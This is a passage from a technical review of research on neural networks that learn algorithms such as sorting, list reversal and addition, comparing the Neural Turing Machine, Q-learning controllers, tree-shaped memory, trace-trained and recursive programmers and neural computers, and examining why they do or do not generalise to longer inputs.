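For copying, Graves and colleagues had stronger evidence. They summarised the trace as a short program, which in slightly different words runs:

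```
go to the starting row
until the end marker arrives:
    write the input vector to this row
    move on one row
go back to the starting row
repeat:
    read this row and output what it holds
    move on one row
```

The heads focused sharply on single rows, and the network read back the same vectors it had written, from exactly the same locations. It used content lookup to jump back to the start of the list and shifts to move along it. "Neural Turing Machines" remarks that a human programmer would do essentially the same in a low-level language.

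Nothing in the program depends on the length of the list, so it should work until the memory is full. The length tests described earlier mostly support this. The researchers also tested longer inputs on two other tasks, repeated copying and finding the next item in a list.

They report no such test for sorting, no number for how closely the straight line fits, and no results for clustered priorities or for lists with collisions. The evidence for sorting consists of a plot of memory locations and learning curves on lists like those used in training, so it is unclear how well the procedure works on other lists. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) nonetheless credits the Neural Turing Machine with significantly better generalization than the LSTM "on each task", and its list of tasks includes priority sort.

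Olah and Carter (2016), in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, were more sceptical, writing that these networks can learn to sort numbers "although they kind of cheat". They do not explain the remark, but they probably mean the use of priorities as addresses. "Cheat" seems too strong for the basic idea, since bucket sort is a legitimate algorithm. A more serious concern is that the network may not reliably handle full buckets.

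### Later runs of the same task

Priority sort became a standard benchmark, and other groups have retrained the Neural Turing Machine on it. Most report error rates but don't examine the procedure the network learned.

Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, trained the Neural Turing Machine five times with five heads on the original task of finding the top 16 of 20 items. They then tested it on outputting all 20 in order. The best network got 24.41 bits wrong per list, while their own variant, which switches between two stored sets of weights during a run, got 20.00 wrong. The test lengthens the output but keeps the input at 20 items, so it provides little evidence about longer lists. Training also didn't require the network to store the four lowest items, because they were never part of the answer. If the vectors had eight bits, as in the copying task, guessing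 those four items at random would produce 16 wrong bits on average, or about two-thirds of the Neural Turing Machine's error.

Le and colleagues examined memory use in their variant and report that its write head often followed the strategy from the original paper, in which an item's priority determines where it is stored. One set of weights handled much of this writing, and the other took over once the output began. The strategy therefore also appeared in another research group's system, though the two systems are closely related.

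A sparse version of the memory probably rules the strategy out. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) allowed the controller to write only to rows it had just read or to the row that had gone unused for longest, so it could no longer simply send an item to a row calculated from its priority. The sparse network still learned priority sort significantly faster than the Neural Turing Machine, averaged over 30 random seeds. It may have stored items wherever there was room and used content lookup to find the next one when reading, but Rae and colleagues don't report what it did. Their result makes it unlikely that calculated addresses are the only way for such a network to learn the task.

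The most detailed later traces come from *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* (Yang and Rush, 2016), which replaces fixed memory rows with a continuous surface, such as a sphere, that the heads move over. Each write adds a new entry at the head's current position without overwriting old ones. On a version of priority sort, the write head jumped back and forth to place the items along an arc in order of priority, and the read head then followed the arc. This closely resembles the original strategy, except that two items with similar priorities can sit at slightly different points instead of having to share a row.

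Yang and Rush trained on lists of 2 to 10 items and tested on lists of 11 to 20. Their best spherical network sorted every test list correctly. Among the comparison networks, a plain LSTM sorted none, and a highly simplified relative of the Neural Turing Machine sorted at most 15%. These are the best scores from a search over settings and three seeds, so they are better evidence of what the design can learn than of how reliably it learns. Still, they suggest that turning priorities into positions can work on lists longer than those in training, and that the fixed number of rows is a large part of the weakness.

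In another of their traces, the network behaved somewhat like the RL-NTM. It wrote most of the items to external memory but kept one in the controller and output it from there. A plot of write locations alone would not have shown that item.

Tests on much longer lists have been less encouraging for the Neural Turing Machine's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which tracks free memory and the order of its writes. *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2021) gave trained networks a memory ten times larger. Under one training method, the larger memory helped with copying and addition, but median performance on sorting fell. *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory* (2024), which draws its priorities from a normal distribution, reports that neither machine generalizes well to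 extreme lengths across the paper's tasks.

In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on lists of 4 to 16 items to return only the four with the lowest priorities. On lists of 50, the Differentiable Neural Computer got 55.8% right, close to chance, while their own system got 72.1%. They did not test the original Neural Turing Machine. Both systems had 26 memory slots, too few to hold all 50 items, but the task doesn't require storing the whole list. A program could keep the four lowest-priority items so far and compare each new item with them, which takes four slots however long the list is. If either network had learned that program reliably, the extra length should have made little difference.

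## Reversal and addition learned by Q-learning

Longer inputs also caused failures in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, by Zaremba, Mikolov, Joulin and Fergus, but here the researchers could identify the procedure the networks had learned. When the task was to reverse a list, some controllers turned the reading head at a point that depended on the list lengths used in training. The correct procedure turns the head at the marker that ends the list, however long the list is.

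The paper's six tasks are copying, reversal, a variant of reversal called walk, adding two numbers, adding three numbers, and multiplying a long number by a single digit. Sorting is not included. The controller reads from a tape or a two-dimensional grid and writes its answer on an output tape. The design also allows for a memory interface, but the experiments didn't use one, so the controller had only its own memory. The RL-NTM also seems to have relied on its controller's memory when it sorted.

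### Learning the value of each move

Q-learning trains the controller to predict Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if it takes action a in situation s, whereas REINFORCE makes rewarded actions more probable. The controller takes the action with the highest prediction, except in 5% of steps, when it chooses at random to keep exploring. In the researchers' released code, an action combines a direction with a decision to write or not, which gives four actions on a tape and eight on a grid.

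Each correct symbol earns a reward of 1, and the run ends at the first mistake. If action a leads from s to s′ and brings reward R, training changes the prediction by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. Backpropagation separately trains the controller to choose the right symbol.

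Early in training, this division of labour means that a correct move often earns no reward because the controller then writes the wrong symbol. The value of the same move therefore changes as the controller gets better at writing symbols. Plain Q-learning failed on most of the tasks, so the researchers made three changes to it.

The dynamic discount divides Q by the number of symbols still to be written. Without it, and with γ = 1, the first move of a perfect run is worth 10 on a list of ten symbols and 100 on a list of a hundred, although the right move is the same. With the division, it is worth 1 on both. The values stay consistent during the run because writing the first of ten symbols contributes 1/10 and the remaining nine contribute 9/10, for a total of 1.

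The Watkins Q(λ) method adds up the rewards the controller receives over a series of steps, instead of relying on a prediction after one step. The series can continue until the next exploratory action, which comes after about 20 steps on average. The received rewards are more reliable here because the predictions lag behind the changing symbol choices.

The last change is a penalty, κ · (Σ Q̂(s, a) − 1)², where Q̂ is the rescaled value, the sum runs over all actions, and κ sets the strength. Ideally the right action has a value of 1 and the others 0. The penalty pushes down the values of wrong actions, including those the controller rarely tries. Using it from the start hurts learning, so the released code applies it only once accuracy exceeds 90%.

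Training began with inputs that take six steps to solve, such as a list of three symbols for reversal. The number of steps rose by four each time the controller reached perfect accuracy. The researchers ran every setting ten times and counted a run as successful only if the network solved 50 test inputs of 100 digits without an error.

### Two ways to reverse a list

In the reversal task, a marker r follows the last symbol. The correct procedure is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which the current state and the symbol under the head determine what happens next. It needs only two states:

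```
right: if the symbol is r, move left and switch to the left state
       otherwise move right and write nothing
left:  write the symbol and move left
```

On the input 4 7 2 r, the head passes the three digits, turns at r and writes 2 7 4 on the way back. On 5 8 1 9 4 7 r, it passes six digits before turning and writes 7 4 9 1 8 5. The machine stays in the right state for the whole outward trip, so the length of the input makes no difference.

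The paper's sketch of the incorrect automaton has four states for moving right, labelled right1 to right4, and one for moving left. Each step to the right uses up one of the four. On the input 4 7 2 r, the machine reads 4 in right1, 7 in right2, 2 in right3 and r in right4, then turns and writes 2 7 4. It behaves the same as the correct automaton on this input.

On 5 8 1 9 4 7 r, the machine reads 9 in right4 and has no right5 to enter. If it turned there and started writing, it would produce 9 1 8 5, which is wrong from the first symbol. A real controller does not have a sequence of labelled states, and its behaviour on longer lists is harder to predict. But its internal state also changes as the head moves, and it has been trained only on the states that occur on short lists.

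The paper calls this "a higher-order form of over-fitting". In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. These controllers could reverse new lists of the training length but failed completely on longer ones, so they would have had a perfect score on a standard test, which uses new lists of the same lengths as in training.

### Evidence from inside the controller

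A controller could fail on long lists for many reasons. To narrow them down, the researchers trained controllers to reverse lists of at most ten symbols, then gave them a longer list and recorded their internal states and their confidence in each move. The longer list had 35 symbols according to the paper's text and 20 according to a caption, both well outside the training range.

The larger controllers became less confident as the head moved along the list. (The text says that confidence in moving left was high at first, which is probably a slip, since the head must first move right.) The two-state automaton doesn't explain this, because it makes the same move at every digit before the marker. The decline makes sense if the controller also responds to how far the head has moved, and training never took the head that far.

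The researchers then compared the controller's internal state at every pair of time steps. If hᵢ is the state at step i, a vector of numbers, and a run has T steps, the autocorrelation between steps i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = ⟨hᵢ − E, hⱼ − E⟩ / σ²

where E = (1/T) Σₖ hₖ is the average state, σ² = (1/T) Σₖ ⟨hₖ − E, hₖ − E⟩ is the average squared distance from it, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A high value means that the two states differ from the average in the same direction.

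Suppose a controller stays in one state u on the way out and another state v on the way back, for the same number of steps each. The average state is then (u + v)/2, and every state differs from it by (u − v)/2 or its negative. The correlation A is therefore 1 for two steps in the same phase and −1 for two steps in different phases. Plotted with time on both axes, A forms two square blocks of high correlation along the diagonal. If the state instead drifts with each move, neighbouring steps still have similar states, but steps far apart in the same phase do not, and the blocks become less distinct.

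A feed-forward controller, which has no memory of its own, showed the two clean blocks. LSTMs with 200 and 400 units showed them only loosely. Zaremba adds in his thesis that larger models moved further from the correct two-state automaton.

The blurred blocks are weaker evidence than the lost confidence. An LSTM's state might vary because it retains recently read digits, which would blur the blocks without affecting when the head turns. The plots also show only one list per controller. Still, the three observations are consistent with one another, and a controller that had learned the two-state automaton should not have produced either the lost confidence or the failures.

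### How much memory the controller needs

The main Q-learning experiments used a 200-unit GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The table shows the share of successful runs for this controller and the feed-forward one, on 100-digit test inputs unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Controller | Plain Q-learning (γ = 1) | All three changes | All three changes, 1,000 digits |
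|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | GRU | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | GRU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversal | feed-forward | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk | GRU | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Walk | feed-forward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers | GRU | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers, with easier early examples | GRU | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplying by one digit | GRU | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The GRU did not succeed at reversal in any setting. The feed-forward controller succeeded in every run with the dynamic discount and Watkins Q(λ), and in 90% of runs when the researchers added the penalty.

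It is surprising that a network without memory can reverse a list, because the symbol under the head doesn't determine the correct action. When the head is over a 7 in the middle of the list, the controller should move right on the way out but write 7 and move left on the way back. The paper doesn't explain how the controller distinguishes the two cases, but the released code contains a function that returns the previous action. If the controller receives that action as input, it can keep moving in the same direction until it reaches r. The previous move then takes the place of the two states, and it doesn't record how far the head has travelled.

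This would make the result depend heavily on a small detail of the interface. OpenAI later included reversal and multi-digit addition in Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, and it warns that subtle differences in the reward or the available actions can drastically change a task's difficulty.

More memory also hurt on a task that the GRU could learn. Under plain Q-learning with γ = 1, success at copying fell from 90% with 200 units to 60% with 400 and 30% with 600. With ten runs per setting, the first drop is only three runs, but success also fell with more units on other tasks. Success at adding two numbers, for example, stayed at 70% with 400 units and fell to 10% with 600.

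The learning method may account for part of this drop. In copying with γ = 1, the correct value of the next move equals the number of symbols left to write. The controller cannot see the end of the list in advance, so it can best estimate that number by counting its steps and relying on the lengths used in training. Plain Q-learning thus encourages position tracking, and the dynamic discount removes that incentive. The paper compares the GRU sizes only under plain Q-learning, so the table can't separate this effect from the effect of size.

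For reversal, however, Q-learning cannot be the whole cause, because recurrent controllers also learned the length-tied procedure when the researchers supplied the correct moves during training. The state comparisons above come from that experiment. The feed-forward controller worked perfectly on copying, reversal and walk in tests of up to 20,000 steps. The researchers blame the recurrent controller, which seems right, but the training examples probably contributed too. If each stage of the curriculum consisted mostly of lists of one length, the marker and the step count would both have predicted when to turn. A recurrent controller could use either cue or a mixture of the two, while a controller that can't count could use only the marker.

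In the walk task, the head moves right until it reaches an arrow, turns in the arrow's direction and copies what it passes. When the arrow points left, this is almost the same as reversal. Yet the GRU learned walk in 90% of runs with the penalty and 10% without it, although the paper's text describes the GRU as failing completely on this task. Too much memory therefore cannot fully explain the GRU's failure on reversal, and nobody has tested why the penalty helped with walk but not reversal.

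Recurrent controllers can learn to reverse lists, as the RL-NTM's direct-access LSTM did. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) describes a different architecture that learned reversal and long binary addition. After training on binary multiplication with numbers of up to 20 bits, this architecture made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

Shrinking the controller doesn't work for every task, because arithmetic needs memory. The feed-forward controller failed completely at addition and multiplication because it couldn't store a carry, and the researchers found no single controller that solved all six tasks. They suggest adding noise to the controller's internal state or restricting it to a small set of discrete values. Either change might make it harder for the controller to keep a separate state for every position, while still letting it store a carry.

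### Three routes to the same sum

Addition also produced procedures that nobody had specified, but these gave correct answers. The two numbers sit in neighbouring rows of a grid, with their last digits aligned, and the head starts on the last digit of the upper number. The controller has to learn the sums of pairs of digits, how to move over the grid, and how to carry. The researchers found that their trained controllers moved the head in three different ways.

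The paper shows the three routes only as arrows on a grid, but a small example shows how different routes can give the same correct answer. To add 47 and 38, the head could start on the 7, move down to the 8, and write 5 with a carry of 1. It could then move left to the 3 and up to the 4, where the controller adds 3, 4 and the carry and writes 8. Alternatively, after writing the 5, the head could go back up to the 7, then left to the 4 and down to the 3. Both routes produce 85 from the same column sums, but returning to the top row takes an extra step per column.

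The reward barely favors the shorter route. Under the dynamic discount, a move that writes nothing leaves the number of remaining symbols unchanged, so it doesn't lower the value of what follows. The penalty may also push a controller towards one route early on. It works best when exactly one action has a value of 1, but in the addition task several moves can lead to a perfect answer and should all have that value. Lowering some of these values would make the controller settle on one route even if it was no better than the others.

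Addition is much more complex than reversal. The paper's conference version estimates that addition needs an automaton with about 30 states, while reversal needs two. The researchers' formula gives 4^(n(n−1)/2) possible automata with n states, which is four for reversal and about 10²⁶² for addition. A program could find the reversal procedure by trying all four, but the GRU with the three changes never learned reversal, although it learned addition in every run.

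The timing of the moves may explain this better than the number of states. In the addition task, the head repeats the same short cycle for every column, so training on short numbers already covers everything the controller needs for the middle of a long one. In the reversal task, the head must keep doing the same thing for the length of the list and then change direction once. Counting steps helps to predict that change on short lists but is misleading on long ones. However, the walk task also has a single turn, so timing does not explain the GRU's success there.

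A wrong procedure can also earn rewards by luck. A random guess at a digit is right half the time in base 2 and a tenth of the time in base 10. The median training time for adding two numbers was 250 minutes in base 2 and about 21 minutes in base 10, even though the base 10 controller has to learn 100 sums of digit pairs instead of four. Base 4 was fastest, at 14.5 minutes. The researchers conclude that an infrequent but reliable reward works better than a frequent but noisy one.

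A controller that follows a sound route can still give wrong answers at some lengths, because it must also carry its internal state accurately from column to column. All ten addition runs were perfect on the 1,000-digit tests, but accuracy on the harder tasks began to drop at several thousand digits. Every multiplication run passed at 100 digits and failed at 1,000. Multiplication has nine possible carries, compared with two for addition, so small errors in the state may more easily turn one carry into another.

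The researchers could see the three addition routes by following the head. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a network without such a head, a one-layer version of the transformer design used in language models. They analysed its internal computation and found that it handled the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different digit positions. They also identified a rare type of sum on which it performed badly.

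## Tree-shaped memory, execution traces and recursion as constraints on learned sorting

The reversal experiments suggest that one way to avoid unintended procedures is to build a system that can't easily learn them. A controller with no memory of its own couldn't count its steps, so it had to turn the head at the end marker. A sorting network needs some memory, but researchers have restricted the layout of that memory, the training examples, how long the controller retains information, and what information it can access.

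### A memory laid out as a tree

Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, gave an LSTM controller with only 20 cells an external memory shaped like a binary tree. The n leaves are the memory cells. Pairs of neighbouring leaves share a parent, and the parents pair up in the same way until a single root remains. Every node holds a vector of 20 numbers.

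The system first loads the whole list into the leaves and fills in the other nodes from the bottom up. A small trained network called JOIN computes each parent's vector from those of its two children. To read an item, the system starts at the root. A second network, SEARCH, computes a probability p from the current node's vector and the controller's state. The system goes right with probability p and left otherwise, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

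The controller reads that leaf and can then output a symbol. A third network, WRITE, changes the leaf's content, for example to mark the item as used. JOIN then recomputes only the nodes on the path back to the root, because no other nodes depend on that leaf.

Each access therefore takes about log₂ n decisions on the way down and as many updates on the way up. The tree has 5 levels for 32 leaves, 7 for 128, and 20 for about a million. The system makes one or two accesses per output symbol, so sorting n items takes on the order of n log n steps. The Neural Turing Machine processes every row of its memory at every step, so it needs at least order n² operations. The tree's speed comes from its design rather than from training, so a badly trained network would run just as fast but sort incorrectly.

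Training uses only input-output pairs. As in the RL-NTM, REINFORCE trains the discrete choices (here the left and right turns) and backpropagation trains everything else. The objective, which also has the same form, is the log probability of the correct output averaged over the possible sequences of turns. This average is a lower bound on the overall log probability of the correct output, which is what the researchers want to maximize.

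Andrychowicz and Kurach got better results after some changes to training. They based the REINFORCE reward on the number of output bits for which the network gave the correct value a probability above 50%. They also added a penalty of α/H(p) for each turn, where H(p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its uncertainty, and α shrinks during training. The penalty is about 1.4α for an even choice and about 18α for a 99% certain one, which discourages the system from settling on a path too early. The curriculum doubled the tree's size whenever the error fell low enough.

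They also tried a version without random turns. It reads an average of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, so backpropagation can train the whole system. This version was slightly easier to train, as Zaremba and Sutskever had suggested a differentiable memory might be. However, it generalized less well to larger memories, and its computation per step grows with n.

### What the tree network learned

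In the sorting task, each item pairs a five-bit key with a five-bit value. The network has to sort the pairs by key and keep pairs with equal keys in their original order. With only 32 possible keys, a random list of eight pairs already contains a repeated key about 61% of the time, so the tests cover ties thoroughly.

After training on lists of up to 32 pairs, the network failed on 1 of 2,500 test lists of the same lengths (0.04%), counting any error in a list as a failure. A plain LSTM failed on 99% of lists, and an LSTM with attention, which can look back over the whole input at each step, failed on 25%.

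The researchers then enlarged the tree to 128 leaves without retraining and tested inputs two to four times longer. They report that the network generalized very well on every task except addition, though it still made occasional mistakes. For example, when merging two sorted lists, it got 0.03% of the output bits wrong, which left errors in 2.48% of the outputs. They also tested the tree without its LSTM controller as a priority queue, a store that always returns the most important item it holds. It made an error in 0.2% of sequences of 128 operations, four times the training length.

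Making the list four times longer adds only two levels to the tree. A small inaccuracy in JOIN might do little harm over seven levels but much more over twenty, so the results don't show how well the network would sort very long lists.

To find out how the network sorted, Andrychowicz and Kurach trained a smaller version with eight leaves and six numbers per node on plain four-bit items. It sorted perfectly, and at each step it went to the smallest unvisited item. They suggest that a natural way to do this is for each inner node to store the smallest unvisited item below it and which side that item is on.

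On 3 1 2 1, the left and right pairs would both pass a 1 up to the root. Ties go to the left, so the system goes to the first 1, writes it and marks it as used. The smallest unused item on the left is now 3, so the system goes right for the other 1, right again for the 2, and finally left for the 3. Computer scientists call this tournament sort, because items are compared in pairs and the smaller one moves up the tree. It is related to heap sort, which Graves and colleagues had hoped to find.

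The researchers could decipher one of the six numbers in each inner node, which was positive exactly when the smallest unused item was on the right. This is good evidence that the small network keeps the results of comparisons in its external memory, unlike the RL-NTM, which apparently relied on its controller. The other five numbers remain unexplained, so nobody has shown how JOIN picks the smaller of two items. The researchers also did not repeat the analysis on the larger network that produced the error rates.

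This approach needs no execution traces, but its tree of summaries and fixed number of descents per output provide much of a tournament sort before training starts. Andrychowicz and Kurach attribute the good sorting results to a built-in bias towards working on intervals of memory. They expect their tree to be worse than the Neural Turing Machine at looking up items by content.

### Whether an LSTM could sort on its own

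Andrychowicz and Kurach also argue that an LSTM alone cannot learn a "real" sorting algorithm, because its memory does not grow with the input. Whether this is right depends on how much information an LSTM cell can store.

If a cell could store a real number exactly, the argument would fail, because a single cell could hold a list of any length. For example, it could store the list 3, 1, 2, 1 by dividing its content by ten at each step and adding a tenth of the new item, which gives 0.3, 0.13, 0.213 and 0.1213 in turn.

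Computers, though, store numbers with finite precision. An LSTM with 20 cells passes 40 numbers from one step to the next, the content and the output of each cell, which take up 1,280 bits at 32 bits each. Suppose it reads a list of key-value pairs once and then has to write the sorted list. If all the keys are equal, it must return the values in their original order, and n five-bit values can form 2⁵ⁿ different lists. Beyond 256 pairs, there are more possible lists than states of the LSTM, so at least two lists must put it in the same state, and it will get at least one of them wrong.

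The argument therefore holds for real hardware, but the limit can be very high. An LSTM that sorts by counting, as the RL-NTM's controller may have done, could store each count in a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which can hold exact counts up to about 16.8 million.

Limited storage also can't explain why LSTMs fail on short lists. Reed and de Freitas trained one with two layers of 256 units to sort up to 20 single digits, and it failed to generalize beyond 25. Storing 25 digits takes about 83 bits, far less than such a network can hold. The LSTM with attention also failed to learn the task, even though it could look back at the whole input and so wasn't limited by storage. Both networks probably failed because of the solutions that training found.

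### Bubble sort from a teacher's traces

Reed and de Freitas trained their Neural Programmer-Interpreter on execution traces from a bubble sort program so that it would learn bubble sort rather than some other sorting procedure.

The system works on an array with three pointers. Two of them mark the neighbours that bubble sort compares, and the third counts the sweeps through the array. The procedure is a hierarchy of small programs. The main program calls one program to make a sweep and another to move the pointers back to the start. The sweep program repeatedly calls a step program, which compares two neighbours, swaps them if necessary and moves both pointers to the right.

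One LSTM runs all of these programs. Its input is the items under the pointers and a vector that identifies the current program. When one program calls another, the system saves the LSTM's state on a stack and starts the new program with a blank state. When that program ends, the caller resumes from its saved state.

The hierarchy also lets the network train on much longer lists. A full bubble sort trace grows with the square of the list length, but the trace of any single program grows at most linearly, and the network can learn each program separately instead of processing the whole trace at once.

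Reed and de Freitas trained their network on 64 execution traces for each array length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in total. It could then sort arrays of up to about 60 digits, three times the longest in training. When all lists had 20 items, the network sorted almost perfectly after eight traces, while an ordinary LSTM trained on input-output pairs needed more than 250 examples to sort well.

A published trace shows the trained network sorting 9 2 5. On the first sweep, it swaps the 9 with the 2 and then with the 5, which gives 2 5 9. It makes two more sweeps without a swap and stops when the third pointer reaches the end. These steps match the teacher's bubble sort exactly, including the sweeps that weren't needed.

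At 60 items or more, though, the sweeps took the wrong number of steps. Reed and de Freitas suspect a problem with counting. The system could detect when a pointer had reached the end of the array, so it did not need to count the steps in a sweep. But the sweep program keeps the same LSTM state through all its calls to the step program, and that state can change with every call. As in the reversal experiments, the network may have learned to rely partly on the number of steps taken. It could then produce the right trace at moderate lengths without learning the teacher's rule for when to stop.

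This method needs a working sorting program and someone to break it down into suitable parts. The network learns to imitate the program, and the training objective penalizes any departure from it, even an improvement.

### Recursion and a proof for every length

Cai and colleagues kept this architecture but changed the traces so that a program can call itself (recursion). The step program compares two neighbours, swaps them if necessary, moves the pointers, and then calls a new copy of itself to handle the rest of the sweep. The new copy starts with a blank LSTM state, so it has no record of how many steps came before. The programs for resetting the pointers and for starting the next sweep work the same way.

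They trained the network with and without recursion on the same problems, then tested it on 30 random lists of each length. They did this for two versions of bubble sort and for quicksort, which splits a list around one item and sorts the two parts separately.

| Task | Training traces | Lists sorted without recursion | Lists sorted with full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, network sees the digits | 100, with at most 2 items | 100% at length 2, 6.7% at 3, 0% at 8 | 100% at every tested length up to 90 |
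| Bubble sort, network sees only comparisons | 3, with 6 or 7 items | 100% up to length 5, 86.7% at 7, 6.7% at 8, 0% at 9 | 100% at every tested length up to 70 |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 items | 100% up to length 7, 73.3% at 11, 30% at 20, 0% at 70 | 100% at every tested length up to 70 |

The comparison-only bubble sort gives the clearest sign that the network without recursion depended on length. The network sorted every list of two to five items, even though its training included no lists that short. It failed on nearly every list of eight items. Cai and colleagues also tried making only the main program of the first version recursive, but this wasn't enough, and the network sorted 23% of three-item lists and none of the eight-item lists.

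These results are not directly comparable with those of Reed and de Freitas, who trained on far more traces and on lists of up to 20 items. A perfect score on lists of 90 items doesn't rule out failure on lists of 900, but Cai and colleagues ruled it out with a proof.

The proof depends on each call starting from a blank state. In the recursive version, a call makes only a few decisions before it ends or passes the remaining work to another call, however long the list is. In the comparison-only bubble sort, the network receives four yes-or-no values: whether the left item is no larger than the right one, whether each of the two pointers is inside the array, and whether the sweep counter has reached the list's length. At most 16 different observations are therefore possible. With so few decisions and possible observations, a call can proceed in only a finite number of ways.

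Cai and colleagues write V for the set of all input sequences that can occur within a single call, M for the trained network, and P for the correct program. They then check that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V

which means that the network and the program always choose the same next step. The result for lists of any length follows by induction. The network and the program start in the same situation. If their steps have been identical so far, the array and the pointers are identical too, and what the current call has observed is one of the sequences in V. The network therefore also takes the same next step as the program. Since this holds at every step, the two traces are the same from start to finish, and the network sorts the list because the program does.

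Without recursion, this check would never end. The LSTM's state carries over from each step of a sweep to the next, so a longer list produces longer input sequences, and V is infinite.

The check can be very small. Cai and colleagues ran the network on inputs that together produce every sequence in V. A single ten-item list was enough for bubble sort, and the list 8 2 1 2 0 8 5 8 3 7 was enough for quicksort. Addition took 20,181 problems because that network receives the digits themselves. The trained networks matched the correct program on every one of these inputs. A finite test can establish perfect generalization, provided the system's structure guarantees that longer inputs produce no new sequences.

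The proof assumes that V is complete. Cai and colleagues derived V by tracing which observations can follow one another in the correct program, and any case they missed would leave a gap in the proof. The proof also assumes that everything outside the network, including the pointers, swaps, sweep counter and comparisons, works at any scale. It covers only valid inputs, which for addition are two numbers of equal length without leading zeros. It applies to one trained network, so another training run would need its own check.

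The method also limits the network's inputs. The original bubble sort gives the network two digits, which makes V much larger, so the researchers replaced the digits with the result of comparing them before attempting the proof. They also had to simplify quicksort, although an earlier version had generalized just as well in tests. For inputs such as images or recorded speech, V could be infinite, and the method would not work.

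This attempt has by far the strongest evidence of them all that the intended procedure was running, but it also required the most work from its designers. They had to supply a correct program, rewrite it recursively, record its traces and work out every situation it could meet. The network itself chose the next call from a handful of observations. Cai and colleagues hoped to reduce this supervision in later work, for example by training on partial or non-recursive traces.

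### A controller that never sees the data

Cai and colleagues hid the digits from the network to make a proof manageable. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2019), in *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture*, built a whole system around the same separation. They set three requirements for an algorithmic solution:

- It must work on new problems of any size. A sorting procedure must handle lists of any length in any initial order.
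- It must not depend on how the data is represented. A procedure learned on hexadecimal numbers must also sort binary ones.
- It must not depend on the subject matter. A procedure learned on numbers must also sort words, as long as someone defines how to compare them.

Their system has two streams of information, data and control. Data modules operate on the items themselves. The controller and its associated modules receive only control signals, such as whether the last operation changed anything, and decide what to read and which operation to apply next. Two linked memories store the data and the control information at matching locations. The control side chooses the location, and the system reads or writes both memories there.

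A head in this system reads or writes exactly one location at a time, so backpropagation can't train its choices. Tanneberg and colleagues used natural evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights and keeps what works. At each iteration, it creates P = 20 copies of the controller with weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. It scores each copy and moves the weights towards the noise that did well:

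θ ← θ + (α / Pσ) · Σ u(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

Here α is the learning rate and u is a score based on each copy's rank. REINFORCE tries random actions, while this method tries random changes to the network that chooses the actions.

The researchers call this reinforcement learning because each copy receives only a single number. They computed that number by comparing the controller's operation and the data it read with the correct choices at every step, giving the data twice as much weight. The controller therefore learned from something close to an execution trace of the intended procedure.

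The 2019 paper uses sorting only as an illustration. Its controller learned to search for solutions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid. In one run, it made its last training error on problems of up to 15 steps and later solved one that took 330,631 steps. With new data modules, the same controller also solved sliding-block puzzles and a robot stacking task, making no errors on 200,000 problems in each setting. This transfer is less surprising because the controller never sees the data. If the new modules send it the same kinds of signals, its task is much the same.

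A revised version, the Neural Harvard Computer, did learn to sort. *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (2021) reports perfect generalization across 11 algorithms, though for sorting only 11 of 15 training runs achieved it. Those runs were trained on lists of around ten items and sorted every test list of about 1,000 items, which takes more than a million steps per list. The memory accesses show that the network goes through the list repeatedly, writing out the smallest remaining item each time. This procedure is the one its designers had used to score the network, and it is close to the selection sort described earlier.

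The other four runs show that a network can produce a correct trace and still be flawed. The network can change the memory location it has just read, and the score gives no direct feedback on these changes. The researchers suggest that some runs learned to alter the stored information slightly when they should have left it alone. The changes were too small to affect any decision on short lists, so these runs earned perfect scores in training, but on long lists the changes built up and caused errors.

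Preparing a new task for this design takes a lot of work. Like an execution trace, its score requires the correct operation and data for every step. The data modules also have to be hand-coded or trained separately, and they must be almost flawless. Tanneberg and colleagues calculate that a module with 99% accuracy would complete 100 steps without an error only 36.6% of the time. In sorting, no run solved the longest training lists when the researchers removed either the mechanism for updating the last location or the one that records which item the system had read before each write.

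## Sorting procedures found by rewarding fewer steps

Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, penalized a controller for every step it took and let it use any procedure, rather than scoring how closely it matched a reference one. They wanted controllers that could sort lists of any length in fewer steps than hand-written programs. Some took fewer steps than the programs they had learned from. Another sorted every test list but took 18 times as many steps as quicksort on lists of 1,000 items, although its interface allowed quicksort.

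### A controller without memory

The controller that produced these results is a small feed-forward network that keeps no memory between steps. Li and colleagues removed recurrent memory because small errors in it build up, and some of their runs take millions of steps. The controller therefore can't store the list in its own memory, as the RL-NTM does. Anything the procedure needs to remember must be in the list itself or in four index variables that point to positions in it.

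At each step, the controller receives 68 bits. These bits record which pointer in every pair is further left, which is on the larger item, and how each pointer's item compares with the items on either side. The controller does not receive the items themselves or the length of the list.

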